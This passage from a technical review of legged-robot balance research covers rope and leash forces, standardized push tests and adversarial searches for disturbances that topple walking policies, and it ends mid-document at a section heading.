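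A rope that pulls upwards also takes weight off the feet. If a support line carries 200 N of a 35 kg robot's 343 N weight, the feet press on the floor with only 143 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they can push sideways with at most 72 N before they slip, compared with 172 N when the line is slack.

A rope can also help a robot. *An Efficient Paradigm for Feasibility Guarantees in Legged Locomotion* (2020) simulates a quadruped descending a 30° ramp on a rope that cancels the downhill part of its weight, so its feet don't slip. The tension shifts the region in which the robot can keep its balance, in the direction opposite to the pull. A planner given the tension can allow for that shift, but an ordinary learned policy doesn't receive this information.

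### How hard a pull a standing robot can hold

A slow, steady pull is a question of leverage. If a rope pulls the robot forwards at height h, it tends to tip the robot over its toes with a turning effect of F · h. The robot's weight resists with m · g · d, where d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the toes. For an upright robot with its centre of mass above the ankles, 0.1 m of foot ahead of them and a rope 0.7 m above the floor:

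F = m · g · d / h = 35 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 0.7 = 49 N

That is about the weight of a 5 kg dumbbell. If the pull is stronger, the robot has to lean or take a step. The limit is lower for a backward pull, which tips the robot over its heels, because feet extend less far behind the ankle than in front of it. With 0.05 m of heel, the limit would be about 25 N.

The pulling tests in *Thor* allow a rough check of the limit set by the size of the feet. A real G1 stood still and pulled with both hands on a horizontal rope at hand height, with 20 trials for each of five differently trained policies. The average peak force was 39 to 60 N, depending on the policy, when the rope pulled the robot forwards, and 27 to 35 N when it pulled the robot backwards. All five policies peaked near this limit, but the agreement is partly luck, because the robots were free to lean and their hands were not necessarily 0.7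 m up.

Leaning raises that limit. Each centimetre the robot moves its centre of mass away from the pull adds about 4.9 N. *Thor* rewards the robot during training for keeping its centre of mass where the turning effects of its weight and the pull cancel. Its G1 reached 168 N while walking backwards, or 49% of the robot's weight, compared with 99 N for the best competing policy. At a rope height of 0.7 m, balancing 168 N takes a shift of 0.34 m, which is longer than the robot's foot. In simulation, the centre of mass did lie outside the area covered by the feet at high loads, so the rope's pull was keeping the robot from falling.

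The effect of a pull therefore depends heavily on where the rope attaches. At 0.1 m above the floor, it would take 343 N to tip the upright robot over its toes, but with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the feet would slip at 172 N. A leash attached low down is more likely to stall the robot than to make it fall.

Four legs give a robot a wider base than two. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), a Unitree Go2 commanded to run at 2.5 m/s stayed on its feet while a person pulled on a rope with a force of up to about 103 N. Quadrupeds are narrower than they are long, so a sideways pull is harder to resist than a pull from the front or back. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports a quadruped that stayed up under steady sideways pulls of 25 to 40 N, where established policies almost always fell.

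Hand-written controllers could lean against the pull of a rope years ago. The quadruped in *Heuristic Planning for Rough Terrain Locomotion in Presence of External Disturbances* (2018) walked against a pull that rose to 75 N, using an estimate of the outside force to correct its posture. It also towed a 12 kg wheelbarrow up a ramp. The force on the robot varied during towing, sometimes abruptly because the rope went slack.

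### Why a hanging robot may thrash

A policy that walks by proprioception can detect a fall only indirectly, from the body's rotation and the change in gravity's direction relative to the body. A robot swinging on a rope produces the same readings.

On the floor, a robot that is tilting further and further should step quickly in the direction of the fall, because the new foothold lets it push itself upright. In the air, the same step finds no foothold, and swinging the leg one way turns the torso the other way, which disturbs the gravity and rotation readings. The tilt remains, so the policy responds to it again 20 milliseconds later. An unloaded leg also reaches its target much faster than one that carries the body, so the leg kicks when it receives a change in joint targets that would have produced a firm push against the floor.

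A hanging robot's leg movements can also make it swing higher. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a 3.4 kg humanoid from a robot arm. Within 15 minutes, it learned by trial and error to swing itself higher using only its hips, knees and ankles. Emergency steps could have the same effect if they happened to fall in time with the swing.

Hanging a robot from a rope can cause problems beyond the loss of ground contact. *Olympus* (2025) describes a jumping quadruped with a learned controller that turns the robot's body in mid-air, so it doesn't rely on ground contact. The controller still oscillated more on a rope than on a rigid test rod, apparently because the robot could swing on the rope.

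In principle, a policy could detect that the robot is hanging, because the joints of a standing leg sag away from their targets under the robot's weight, while those of a hanging leg follow their targets closely. But if the robot never hung from anything in training, the network was never rewarded for using this difference. That would account for the H1 that thrashed with its feet off the floor in July 2025, if its operators' explanation is right.

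### Training with a rope in the simulator

The most direct remedy is to let the policy hang from a rope in training. Dong and colleagues did this with HAFO in November 2025. HAFO controls a G1 with two policies that learn together, one for the 15 joints of the legs and waist and one for the 14 joints of the arms. In the simulator, a virtual spring and damper pull on the body:

m · a = Kp · (x_des − x) + Kd · (v_des − v) + f

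Here x, v and a are the position, speed and acceleration of the body, x_des and v_des are the position and speed the spring pulls it towards, and f is any other outside force. Moving x_des further away increases the tension. The damping term, with Kd, was important because without it the simulated body oscillated strongly. Unlike a rope, the spring in this equation can push as well as pull, and slack is simulated by switching the spring force off for periods. Dong and colleagues randomized the point of attachment, the cycle of the force and when it dropped out. They also used a force curriculum, in which the spring force started low and rose during training.

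When the rope's spring force is zero, HAFO rewards the legs for following the velocity command and penalizes the robot for holding its body at the wrong height. When the spring pulls, HAFO drops both terms, so it never penalizes the robot for missing a speed that the rope makes impossible. It instead rewards the legs for staying near their default posture and adds penalties for high torque, fast joint motion and abrupt changes in output. Under tension, the policy mostly learns to hold its legs still, so these results provide little evidence about walking against a leash. The policy also receives no signal that the rope is taut and has to infer this from its body readings.

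Dong and colleagues tested hanging robots in a different simulator from the one used for training. They measured how far the arms strayed from their intended angles and how much the controller's output changed between steps, with smaller changes meaning smoother motion.

| Controller | Change in output | Arm error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| HAFO | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| HAFO without the separate arm policy | 1.60 | 0.27 |
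| Baseline with pre-programmed arm motion | 2.49 | 0.27 |
| HAFO without force training | 4.52 | 1.16 |
| Baseline with fixed arms | 5.66 | 0.29 |

These are the values in the paper's table. Its text swaps the two HAFO figures.

Without force training, HAFO's output changed about twelve times as much from step to step, which is strong evidence that the training helps. But the variant without an arm policy, which had the same force training, was still four times as jerky as full HAFO. One baseline scored better than the HAFO variant without force training, although the baseline's results varied widely. The jerkiness of a policy without force training evidently also depends on other details of its design.

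Dong and colleagues lifted a real G1 off the ground, had it do remote-controlled work while hanging and set it down again. Only HAFO completed the whole sequence. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so each controller may have had only one attempt. HAFO could also start up while hanging. Normally, operators have to put the robot's feet on the floor, adjust its posture and start the policy before releasing the rope. A policy that can safely start in the air would remove the risk of getting that order wrong. The team also extended the method to the 70 kg H1-2, but only in simulation.

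### Giving the policy an estimate of the force

HAFO's solution requires somebody to think of ropes beforehand. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, took a more general approach and gave a G1's policy a running estimate of the outside force, whatever its source. The estimate comes from a disturbance observer, a calculation based on the same momentum balance as Yim and colleagues' vine detector but applied to the whole body:

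τe = dp/dt − β − τm

Here τe is the outside force and torque, p is the momentum of the body and all its joints, τm is the effect of the motors, and β combines gravity with effects that depend on speed. To avoid calculating dp/dt, the observer lets an estimate e drift towards the true value at a rate K:

de/dt = K · (τe − e)

It then keeps track of a helper quantity, z = e − K · p, which changes according to

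dz/dt = −K · (β + τm + e)

At each step, the observer updates z and calculates the estimate as e = z + K · p. The right-hand side can be computed from the joint readings, the motor commands and the body's speed.

ADAPT's observer includes the torso's motion, so unlike the vine detector, it doesn't assume that the torso is steady. But it needs a measurement of the body's speed, which joint sensors alone can't provide, so the real G1 used a laser scanner. When Lyu and colleagues applied known torques to four joints of a walking robot, the observer tracked them closely in simulation. On the real robot, it matched their timing and relative size but had larger errors, partly because of joint friction and an imperfect motor model.

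ADAPT first learned to walk without outside forces, then with forces that rose to at most 40 N. In simulation, Lyu and colleagues pulled on the torso for ten seconds at a time with up to 60 N, using ten random seeds for each condition. ADAPT kept closer to the commanded speed and drifted less than an otherwise identical policy without the estimate, especially under strong pulls. They measured drift rather than counting falls, so the results don't show how much harder the robot is to topple with ADAPT.

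The hardware test used weights attached to the robot's right hand, with three trials per policy at each combination of load and speed. Under the other policy, the weight pulled the robot's upper body over, and the robot veered further off course as the load grew. With ADAPT, the robot tilted its torso away from the load and walked straighter, including with 4 kg, which Lyu and colleagues class as outside the training range. Four kilograms weigh about 39 N, close to the 40 N limit on the training forces, so the load was probably unfamiliar more because it was a real mass carried on one side than because of the size of the force.

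ADAPT is currently useful against loads and steady pulls, but it is far too slow for a rope that suddenly goes taut. Its observer has K = 3 per second, compared with 25 for the vine detector, and a filter then removes most changes faster than 1 Hz. In the example of the 10,000 N/m rope, the observer would have registered about 16% of the peak force by the time it occurred, and the filter would have let through less than 1%. A higher K would speed up the observer but also amplify sensor noise. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the delay for sudden pushes and suggest a separate observer for fast disturbances.

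### Leashes as instructions

Sometimes the robot should give way to a pull. For example, a robot that guides a blind person has to, because the person uses the leash or handle to show it where to go.

*System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) measured real guide dogs with a force gauge and found that they mostly pulled with a moderate force of less than 40 N, even when the dog was strong. The leash's change between slack and taut caused more trouble for early designs than the force did. In *Robotic Guide Dog* (2021), a small quadruped leads a blindfolded person through narrow spaces and has to plan for a leash that switches between the two states. *Quadruped Guidance Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2022) uses an elastic rope and a motorised reel, which winds string in and lets it out to keep the tension at a chosen value.

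*Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* (DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang, 2023) trained a policy on simulated tugs. Frequent small backward pushes represented a person following on a taut leash, and rarer, larger ones represented deliberate tugs. Each controller then underwent 1,000 simulated trials with pushes of 25 to 100 N lasting up to half a second. The learned policy fell in 17.6% of the trials, compared with 59.9% for a conventional controller. Without its force estimate the policy fell in 19.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the training rather than the estimate. The simulated tugs were sudden changes in the robot's velocity, so this was closer to an ordinary push test than to a test with a rope.

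On a real Unitree A1, the estimator correctly distinguished left tugs from right ones in all ten trials with an experienced user and in 70% of 30 trials with beginners. With an acceleration sensor alone, accuracy was 20% and 13%, respectively. DeFazio and colleagues excluded two other trials because the robot fell over and the data were not saved. Excluding them is reasonable when judging tug detection, but they were the most interesting trials for physical safety.

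The leash-following Go1 that Wang, Yang and colleagues presented in September 2026 responds more smoothly. It ignores estimated pulls below 10 N. Larger pulls add 0.05 m/s per newton to the commanded speed in the direction of the pull, so a 20 N pull gives 1 m/s. The robot also turns to face the person pulling. The real robot followed an elastic tether forwards, around a 180° turn and through tighter curves.

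In this arrangement the rope sets the velocity command, so the two no longer conflict. If its leash caught on a post, a robot that follows the pull would probably walk back towards the post and loosen the leash. The response is slow, though. When the team put a 5 kg dumbbell on the standing robot and later took it off, the force estimate took about a second to settle each time. In checks with a spring scale, the estimate was off by 1.3 N for a 41 N pull along the body and by 5.1 N for a 45 N pull to the side.

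### Support lines that pull robots over

Hu and colleagues point out that when humanoids learn on real hardware, the fixed gantry meant to protect a robot from falls often drags it and makes it fall before its policy has become stable. When a robot walks away from the point directly below its suspension, the line tightens and pulls it back and up.

Hu and colleagues instead used a robot arm that held the humanoid by four ropes, elastic to avoid abrupt forces, and moved along with it over a treadmill. To test whether the arm's movement helped, they also trained a policy with the arm fixed in place. The fixed arm often dragged the humanoid back and slowed its learning. Even when tested with the arm moving freely, this policy walked less steadily than the one trained with a moving arm, with almost three times as much forward and backward tilt. They repeated each training run with three random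 seeds, and the robot was only 0.56 m tall, so the size of the effect on a full-size humanoid is unknown.

Too much support can also give misleading results. Another policy trained with the arm held high and improved very quickly because the ropes carried part of its weight. Its performance collapsed when the team lowered the arm by only 2 cm for the test. A humanoid walking below a tight support line is therefore weak evidence that it can walk without one, and a fall on such a line isn't necessarily caused by the policy. Reports of hardware tests would be easier to interpret if they gave the tension in the line.

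Green, Smit-Anseeuw and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Control of a Recovery System for Legged Robots*, built a line that avoids much of this. It normally follows the robot without pulling on it, and tightens only to catch the robot after a failure or to provide a chosen amount of upward support. They tested it on a two-legged robot that moves in a single plane, so a version for free-walking humanoids would also have to follow the robot sideways.

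### When a taut rope breaks

A robot that has adapted to a pull is left off balance if the pull ends suddenly. The *Thor* robot, when pulling with 168 N, leans so far that it needs the rope to stay up. If the rope broke, the ground would still push on its feet with the 168 N that had balanced the pull, accelerating the 35 kg body at 4.8 m/s² in the direction of the lean. After a tenth of a second, the robot would be moving at about 0.5 m/s, as if somebody had shoved it while it was already off balance.

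A force estimate could make this worse. With ADAPT's settings, the estimate would still be above half its earlier value 0.3 seconds after the pull ended, so the policy would keep the robot leaning as if the rope were still pulling.

No published experiment appears to have broken or released a taut rope while a robot running a learned policy was leaning against it. *Thor* records robots straightening up as the load gradually decreases, but its force measurements exclude the moments when the rope tightened or the robot became unstable. HAFO's training removes the rope force at random moments, but its tests don't examine those moments separately. The closest test is in *Feeling Through the Load* (2026), which applies a force to a load-carrying quadruped for two seconds and then allows three seconds for recovery. Its compliance scores measure how far the robot yields to the force, and it doesn't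 separately report how many robots fell after the force stopped.

The missing test would need only inexpensive equipment: a quick-release hook, a force gauge and a second, slack line to catch the robot. Experimenters would increase the pull from trial to trial until the robot fell on release.

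## Push tests in simulation and in the laboratory

For decades, researchers tested the balance of legged robots by shoving and kicking them, poking them with hockey sticks and throwing yoga balls at them. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) argues that such pushes are neither repeatable nor fair to the robots being compared.

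### How to specify a push

A push has a force, a duration, a direction, a height above the floor and a timing within the robot's stride. Force alone is not enough to compare pushes. A push of 150 N for 0.1 s delivers an impulse of 15 newton-seconds, while 50 N for 1 s delivers 50. If the legs did nothing, the first push would change the speed of a 35 kg Unitree G1 by 0.43 m/s, and the second, with a third of the force, would change it by 1.43 m/s.

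Impulse works well for comparing short pushes, but for longer ones the reader needs both the force and the duration. The short push lasts 0.1 s, or five control steps of a 50 Hz policy, and probably ends before the robot can put a foot down in a new place. The long push lasts 1 s, or 50 control steps, so the robot has time to lean and step against it.

The height of a push determines how much it tips the robot. A push level with the centre of mass mostly shifts the body, but a push of 15 N·s applied 0.3 m above that point also adds 4.5 N·m·s of angular momentum. The timing of the push within the stride matters too, because it determines which foot is free to move. A biped pushed to the left with its left foot in the air can put that foot down further out. If it is standing on its left foot, it has to cross its legs or wait for the next step.

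Pushes in training often have no point of contact. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) trains its policy with sudden changes of up to 0.5 m/s in the body's horizontal velocity, at most five seconds apart. It also applies sudden changes in rotation and longer-lasting torso forces of up to 25 N. A jump in velocity is instantaneous and moves the whole body at once, so it only roughly matches a shove at the chest.

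Dividing the impulse by the robot's weight makes robots of different sizes easier to compare. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) does this for Bolt, a biped with point feet. The paper gives the example of an impulse equal to 4% of body weight applied for one second, which changes a robot's speed by about 0.39 m/s whatever its mass.

### Hitting a humanoid with a ram

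Weng and colleagues' 2023 study appears to be the first attempt at a standardized push test on a real legged robot. They borrowed a pneumatic linear impactor, a ram driven by compressed air, from research on injuries in car crashes and ice hockey. The ram weighed 6.4 kg and struck 99.2 cm above the floor with a face of about 15 by 10 cm. At a given air pressure, its speed was repeatable to within 0.1 m/s.

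Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, walked in place while the ram hit it from the front. Foam protected both the robot and the ram. A loose line to an overhead rail kept Digit from hitting the floor, so the team judged falls from the operator's observations and the recorded motion. For each controller, they started at a low pressure and raised it gradually, stopping after two falls in a row to spare the hardware.

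They measured each hit by the ram's momentum just before contact, which is its mass times its speed, in kg·m/s (equivalent to newton-seconds). They chose momentum because the force of a hit depends partly on the robot. A momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s absorbed over 0.05 seconds gives an average force of 528 N, but over 0.03 seconds it gives 880 N. In the recordings, the ram slowed at different rates depending on the controller, so a test specified in newtons would have given different controllers different hits.

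The ram sometimes bounced back, which made the impulse on the robot larger than the ram's momentum before contact. A rebound at 0.5 m/s would add 3.2 kg·m/s. A robot whose controller holds the body stiffly could therefore receive a somewhat larger push from the same air pressure.

Weng and colleagues made 36 hits in total. They plot the individual falls rather than giving a fall rate for each controller, but they report these outcomes:

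| Controller | How it works | Hits | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM | Model-based | 13 | Best overall; withstood 26.4 kg·m/s |
| AR | An older version of the manufacturer's controller, method undisclosed | 14 | Fell at 24.9, recovered at 27.1, fell at 27.3 kg·m/s |
| TL | A learned planner on top of model-based joint control | 9 | Recovered and fell at almost the same momentum, 20.6 kg·m/s |

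The best result, 26.4 kg·m/s, is close to the 26.5 kg·m/s average for Olympic boxers' straight punches, though a boxing glove and a foam-covered ram aren't directly comparable. A hit of this size would change the speed of a 35 kg G1 by 0.75 m/s, about 1.5 times the 0.5 m/s of a typical training push.

The manufacturer's controller survived one harder hit, at 27.1 kg·m/s, but Weng and colleagues rank TM first on its overall results. Either ranking is uncertain because there were so few hits.

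### Why a robot has no single push limit

With the manufacturer's controller, Digit fell when the ram struck at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. With the partly learned controller, Digit recovered at 3.214 m/s but fell at 3.216 m/s. The difference of 0.002 m/s is far too small to explain the fall, so something else must have differed between the two hits.

The timing of the push within the stride is an obvious possible cause. Weng and colleagues recorded which foot was on the ground and whether the other was rising or descending, but they deliberately left the timing to chance. They thought it would be unfair to push every controller at the same chosen moment, because controllers step in different ways. Small differences in the robot's position and sway may also have contributed. The study didn't try to establish the cause.

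Each strength of push has some probability of causing a fall, so a robot can easily fall after one push and stay upright after a harder one. Over many trials, harder pushes will usually cause more falls. It would be useful to report the whole curve of fall probability against push strength, or at least the impulse at which the robot falls in, say, 5% of trials.

The largest push that a robot has survived is a poor measure of its robustness, because it depends on the number of attempts. A robot that falls in 80% of pushes at some strength still has an 89% chance of surviving at least one of ten. Stopping a test after two falls in a row can instead underestimate robustness. At a strength where the robot falls half the time, there is a one-in-four chance that the first two pushes will end the test before any harder ones are tried.

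In the Bolt study, experimenters pushed the robot more than 300 times and recorded the largest impulse it withstood in each 45° range of directions. The robot resisted pushes to its back and sides better than pushes to its front and most of its corners. One corner seemed unusually strong, but the paper attributes this to too few pushes from that direction.

Dong and colleagues tested HAFO, their rope-trained G1 policy, with a similar search. In simulation, they increased constant forces and one-second forces in eight horizontal directions until the robot lost its balance. HAFO tolerated more force than the version without force training in most directions, but not all. Testing eight directions is much better than testing one, though each threshold would be more informative with a fall rate.

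### Later tests and standards

Push tests are not the only tests that are hard to repeat. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, adapted a standard test of positioning accuracy from industrial robots and ran it three times on a robot arm and three times on a G1 humanoid. The arm's average error was 0.017 mm every time, with almost no variation. The G1's average and spread both changed noticeably from one run to the next, so two laboratories could test the same humanoid competently and still get different results.

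Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, returned to push tests, using a swinging pendulum to hit a Unitree Go2 running its manufacturer's controller. They measured how far each hit had shifted and turned the robot once it settled. This gives a measurement for every hit rather than only a record of whether the robot fell, which helps when trials are expensive. But a robot scores better by staying in place, even when taking two quick steps to avoid a fall would be safer. Their main aim was to obtain tighter confidence limits from few trials.

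Their procedure follows a draft by the standards body ASTM. According to ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), which names Bowen Weng as the technical contact, work on the draft began in June 2023 because no standard existed in this area. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists the draft as the group's only proposed standard and lists no active ones. Chen and Weng still described the draft as a work item in August 2026.

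An international standard for legged locomotion, ISO 18646-5, appeared in 2026. China Central Television reports in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) that the standard covers performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles, and perception and decision-making. The report doesn't mention pushes. The scope statement in BSI's *Robotics. Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* rules out using the standard to verify safety requirements, so passing its tests would not certify that a robot is safe to stand next to.

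A separate ISO safety standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is at the committee draft stage. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a household robot or a remote-controlled fighting humanoid.

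China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026) describes requirements such as a stable walking speed of at least 1 m/s on flat ground and a whole-body control cycle of at most 20 milliseconds, but mentions no push test. A further set of standards on test methods, including those for motion control, could still add one. Drafting of that set began in August 2026, according to *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (Securities Times, 2026).

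### Pushing harder than in training

Simulated robots don't break, so experimenters can push them far beyond the range used in training. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) trained quadruped policies with pushes of 50 to 150 N and 8 to 15 newton-seconds, then tested them with 0.1-second pushes of 50 to 300 N (5 to 30 newton-seconds). In each run, the robot walked forward at 0.3 m/s and received one push from a random horizontal direction.

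The study compared ways of setting joint stiffness, the gain Kp in the PD formula. Two baseline policies used a fixed stiffness of 20 or 50. The others set stiffness between 20 and 60 during walking, either for each joint separately or for groups of joints.

The published success rates are cumulative, so the figure for pushes below 300 N includes all the easier pushes. The last column shows the rate for the hardest band alone, calculated by subtraction on the assumption that the pushes were spread evenly over the range.

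| Stiffness | Below 150 N | Below 300 N | 250 to 300 N (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for each joint | 98.7% | 90.4% | 78% |
| Chosen for each leg | 99.7% | 85.7% | 59% |
| Chosen for each type of joint | 100% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Fixed at 20 | 99.1% | 83.1% | 56% |
| Fixed at 50 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 49% |

Performance declined gradually as pushes grew stronger, with no sudden drop at the edge of the training range. With stiffness chosen for each leg, the estimated success rate was 99% for pushes between 100 and 150 N, 94% between 150 and 200 N, and 76% between 200 and 250 N. A policy can evidently handle pushes somewhat harder than those it was trained on.

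However, results within the training range were a poor guide to which policy would do best beyond it. The policy that chose a stiffness for every joint did slightly worse than all the others below 150 N and clearly better above 200 N. It also followed speed commands least accurately. Spoljaric and colleagues preferred the policy that chose one stiffness per leg, which had the best speed tracking and the second-best overall success under pushes. All these push tests ran in the simulator used for training, so they don't show how much of the extra margin would carry over to a real robot.

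*Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (Yeom, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) shows that robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. The team trained a G1 to walk and use its hands at the same time, with random targets for the hands and random forces on them, including sustained forces and short impulses. To find out what the forces contributed, the team trained another policy with the hand targets but without the forces. Each success rate below comes from 90 simulated episodes, with identical conditions for both policies.

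| Test | With force training | Without force training |
|---|---|---|
| No outside force | 77.8% | 56.7% |
| Steady load on one hand | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Push on the hands | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Push on the torso | 62.2% | 23.3% |
| Push on the torso while crouching | 48.9% | 16.7% |

Removing the forces from training barely changed success under a steady load but cut success under torso pushes by almost two thirds. Practice with hand targets probably explains the first result, since a policy trained with neither targets nor forces succeeded only 41.1% of the time under the steady load. Reaching in many directions makes the robot shift its weight, much as it must to hold a load. Reaching doesn't teach the fast recovery that a sudden push requires.

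In all but the crouching test, these percentages also depend on whether the robot reached its hand targets within four seconds and kept its hands close to them. The policy without force training was already 21 points behind when nothing disturbed it. The crouching test counts only falls, so it is more direct evidence about balance. In that test, the policy without force training fell in 83% of episodes, compared with 51% for the policy with it.

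Yeom and colleagues also varied the strength of the torso pushes. At 40 N, the policies with and without force training performed about equally. At 60 N, success was 20% without force training and 37 to 38% with it. At 80 N, the policy without force training failed every time, while the other still succeeded in 13 to 18% of episodes. A test at 40 N alone would not have shown the difference. These pushes are labelled only in newtons, so they can't be compared with those of Spoljaric and colleagues.

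On the real G1, the difference between the two policies under torso pushes nearly disappeared. The policy without force training withstood 8 of 10 pushes, and the policy with it withstood 9. Experimenters pushed the robot by hand and did not measure the force, so the pushes may have been mild, like the 40 N pushes in simulation. The difference was still clear when they pushed the robot's hands, where the policy without force training succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the policy with it succeeded in 9. Testing only torso pushes would have made the two policies look about equally safe.

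### Learned against model-based controllers

Direct comparisons under the same pushes are rare, and the two available here have opposite results. In the leash study by DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang, the learned controller did better, falling in 17.6% of simulated trials compared with 59.9% for the conventional controller. In the Digit tests, the model-based controller withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, while the partly learned one fell at 20.6 kg·m/s.

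The Digit result is weak evidence against learned policies. Both controllers used the same kind of model-based calculation to move the joints, and learning affected only the higher-level planning. They also differed in step timing, foot clearance and body height, any of which could have changed the outcome. The test in the leash study suited the learned policy, which was trained on sudden tugs in simulation. Each study also used only one controller of each kind, and better tuning of the losing controller might have reversed either result.

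Both studies date from 2023. A more useful comparison would test a current learned policy and a current model-based controller on the same robot, hitting it with the same ram enough times at each strength to estimate the probability of a fall.

### What push tests leave out

The Digit tests used one push direction and one push height, and the robot was only walking in place on a laboratory floor. Direction alone can change the results considerably. All of Spoljaric and colleagues' quadruped policies resisted pushes along the walking direction better than pushes from the side, so a test from the front alone would have overstated how well they resist pushes.

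Testing every combination on hardware is hardly practical. Eight directions, five strengths, four moments in the stride, three heights and three walking speeds make 1,440 conditions. Testing each one ten times would take 14,400 hits, 400 times as many as Digit received. A simulator can run that many, but random sampling may miss a rare, dangerous combination. Some researchers therefore train an adversary to look for one.

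Push tests are also usually run on flat ground. Spoljaric and colleagues walked their real robot over grass, mud and sand, but ran their push tests only on a flat floor in simulation. On sand, a recovery step may sink or slide, so a robot could fall after a push that it would survive on concrete.

Most tests also apply one disturbance at a time. A robot on a leash may already be using part of its balance margin when somebody bumps into it. In the earlier rope example, a steady forward pull of 25 N would be about half the pull the upright robot can withstand, leaving much less margin for a push in the same direction. Training sometimes combines steady forces with sudden pushes, as in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, but a fall rate from tests with pushes alone doesn't measure how well the robot handles both together.

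## Searches for the smallest disturbance that topples a robot

In an adversarial search, a second network, the adversary, receives the robot's state at every control step and learns which disturbances make it fall. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against ANYmal, a quadruped of roughly 50 kg. Enough force topples any robot, so they searched for mild disturbances that a working robot could plausibly meet.

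### How the adversary learns

The walking policy stays fixed during the search. The adversary can change the velocity command, the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and the external forces on its body or feet. It doesn't change the joint readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

The adversary also learns by reinforcement learning. When the aim is a fall, its reward at each step is:

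reward = −1 + 0.1 · g + 0.05 · ω² + 5 · (excess torque)

The −1 applies until the robot fails, so the adversary gets the best total by causing a quick fall. The tilt measure g is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, ω is the speed at which the body rolls and pitches, and the last term counts joint torque beyond a set limit. These three terms give the adversary partial credit when the robot wobbles but recovers, which helps it improve long before it causes its first fall.

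A more obvious design would give the adversary the negative of the walking policy's own reward. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the robot stayed up. Under this design, the adversary gains points when the robot walks badly but stops gaining them after a fall, because a fallen robot scores zero. If the walker loses one point for each staggering step and 500 steps remain, the adversary gets 500 points by keeping the robot staggering and no more points once it falls.

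| Adversary's reward | Training rounds to settle | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 240 | Yes |
| Walking reward reversed | 320 | No |
| Without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| Without the tilt or shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |

Reversing the reward can still work in other set-ups. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used it to falsify a simulated quadruped's sensor readings in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, and report more falls than with earlier attack methods. Whether it works probably depends on how the walking reward scores a fall compared with bad walking.

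An unrestricted adversary tends to jump between the largest push in one direction and the largest in the other, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalized large weights in the adversary's network. The network's output can change by at most L times as much as its input, where L is the product of the sizes of its layers' weights, so a smaller L forces smoother disturbances.

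For their hardest target, the researchers also limited how much each disturbance could change in a 0.02-second step, to a tenth of its maximum. An orientation error limited to 3° therefore needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

### A simple policy that passed every push test

The first target was a small policy without a camera or memory, walking forwards at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, but could push sideways in only one direction.

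Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard tests under the same limits: a constant random force, a random force redrawn every two seconds, a maximum force whose random direction changed every two seconds, and a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The adversary toppled the robot every time, while none of the standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. That result alone doesn't rule out a fall rate of up to about 0.3% under the standard tests.

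The comparison somewhat favours the adversary, because it could change its force at every control step. A random force redrawn equally often would have been a useful fifth test, though it would probably have had little effect because rapid random pushes largely cancel. Ten equal pushes in random directions typically add up to about three times the impulse of one, rather than the ten times they would reach if they all pointed the same way.

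Random testing is also very unlikely to produce a long harmful sequence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fall requires ten successive pushes and that each must lie in the worst eighth of all directions. Which eighth is worst can change with every push, because it depends on which feet are on the ground and how the body is moving. The chance that ten random pushes all lie in it is:

(1/8)¹⁰ = 1/1,073,741,824

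That is about one in a billion. A longer trial contains more chances. A 30-second trial with five pushes per second has 141 possible starting points for such a sequence, but even in 1,000 of these trials, there is only about a 1 in 7,600 chance that one would occur.

An adversary avoids these odds because it receives a score along the way. If the effect of each push were clear at once, it could try all eight directions for the first push, keep the best and move on to the second, which would take 80 tries for ten pushes. Training takes far more tries because a push may do no visible harm until several steps later.

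Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, so Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot. Each had five minutes with joysticks that could push the robot with up to 100 N per axis and change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes per second and without access to the joint readings needed 1.38 seconds, or about seven changes. The volunteers had much less practice than the adversary, so the contest doesn't establish the limit of human skill. But 97 of them failed to topple a fragile policy, which suggests that surviving manual pushes in the laboratory is weak evidence that a robot is robust.

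### Toppling a competition-tested policy

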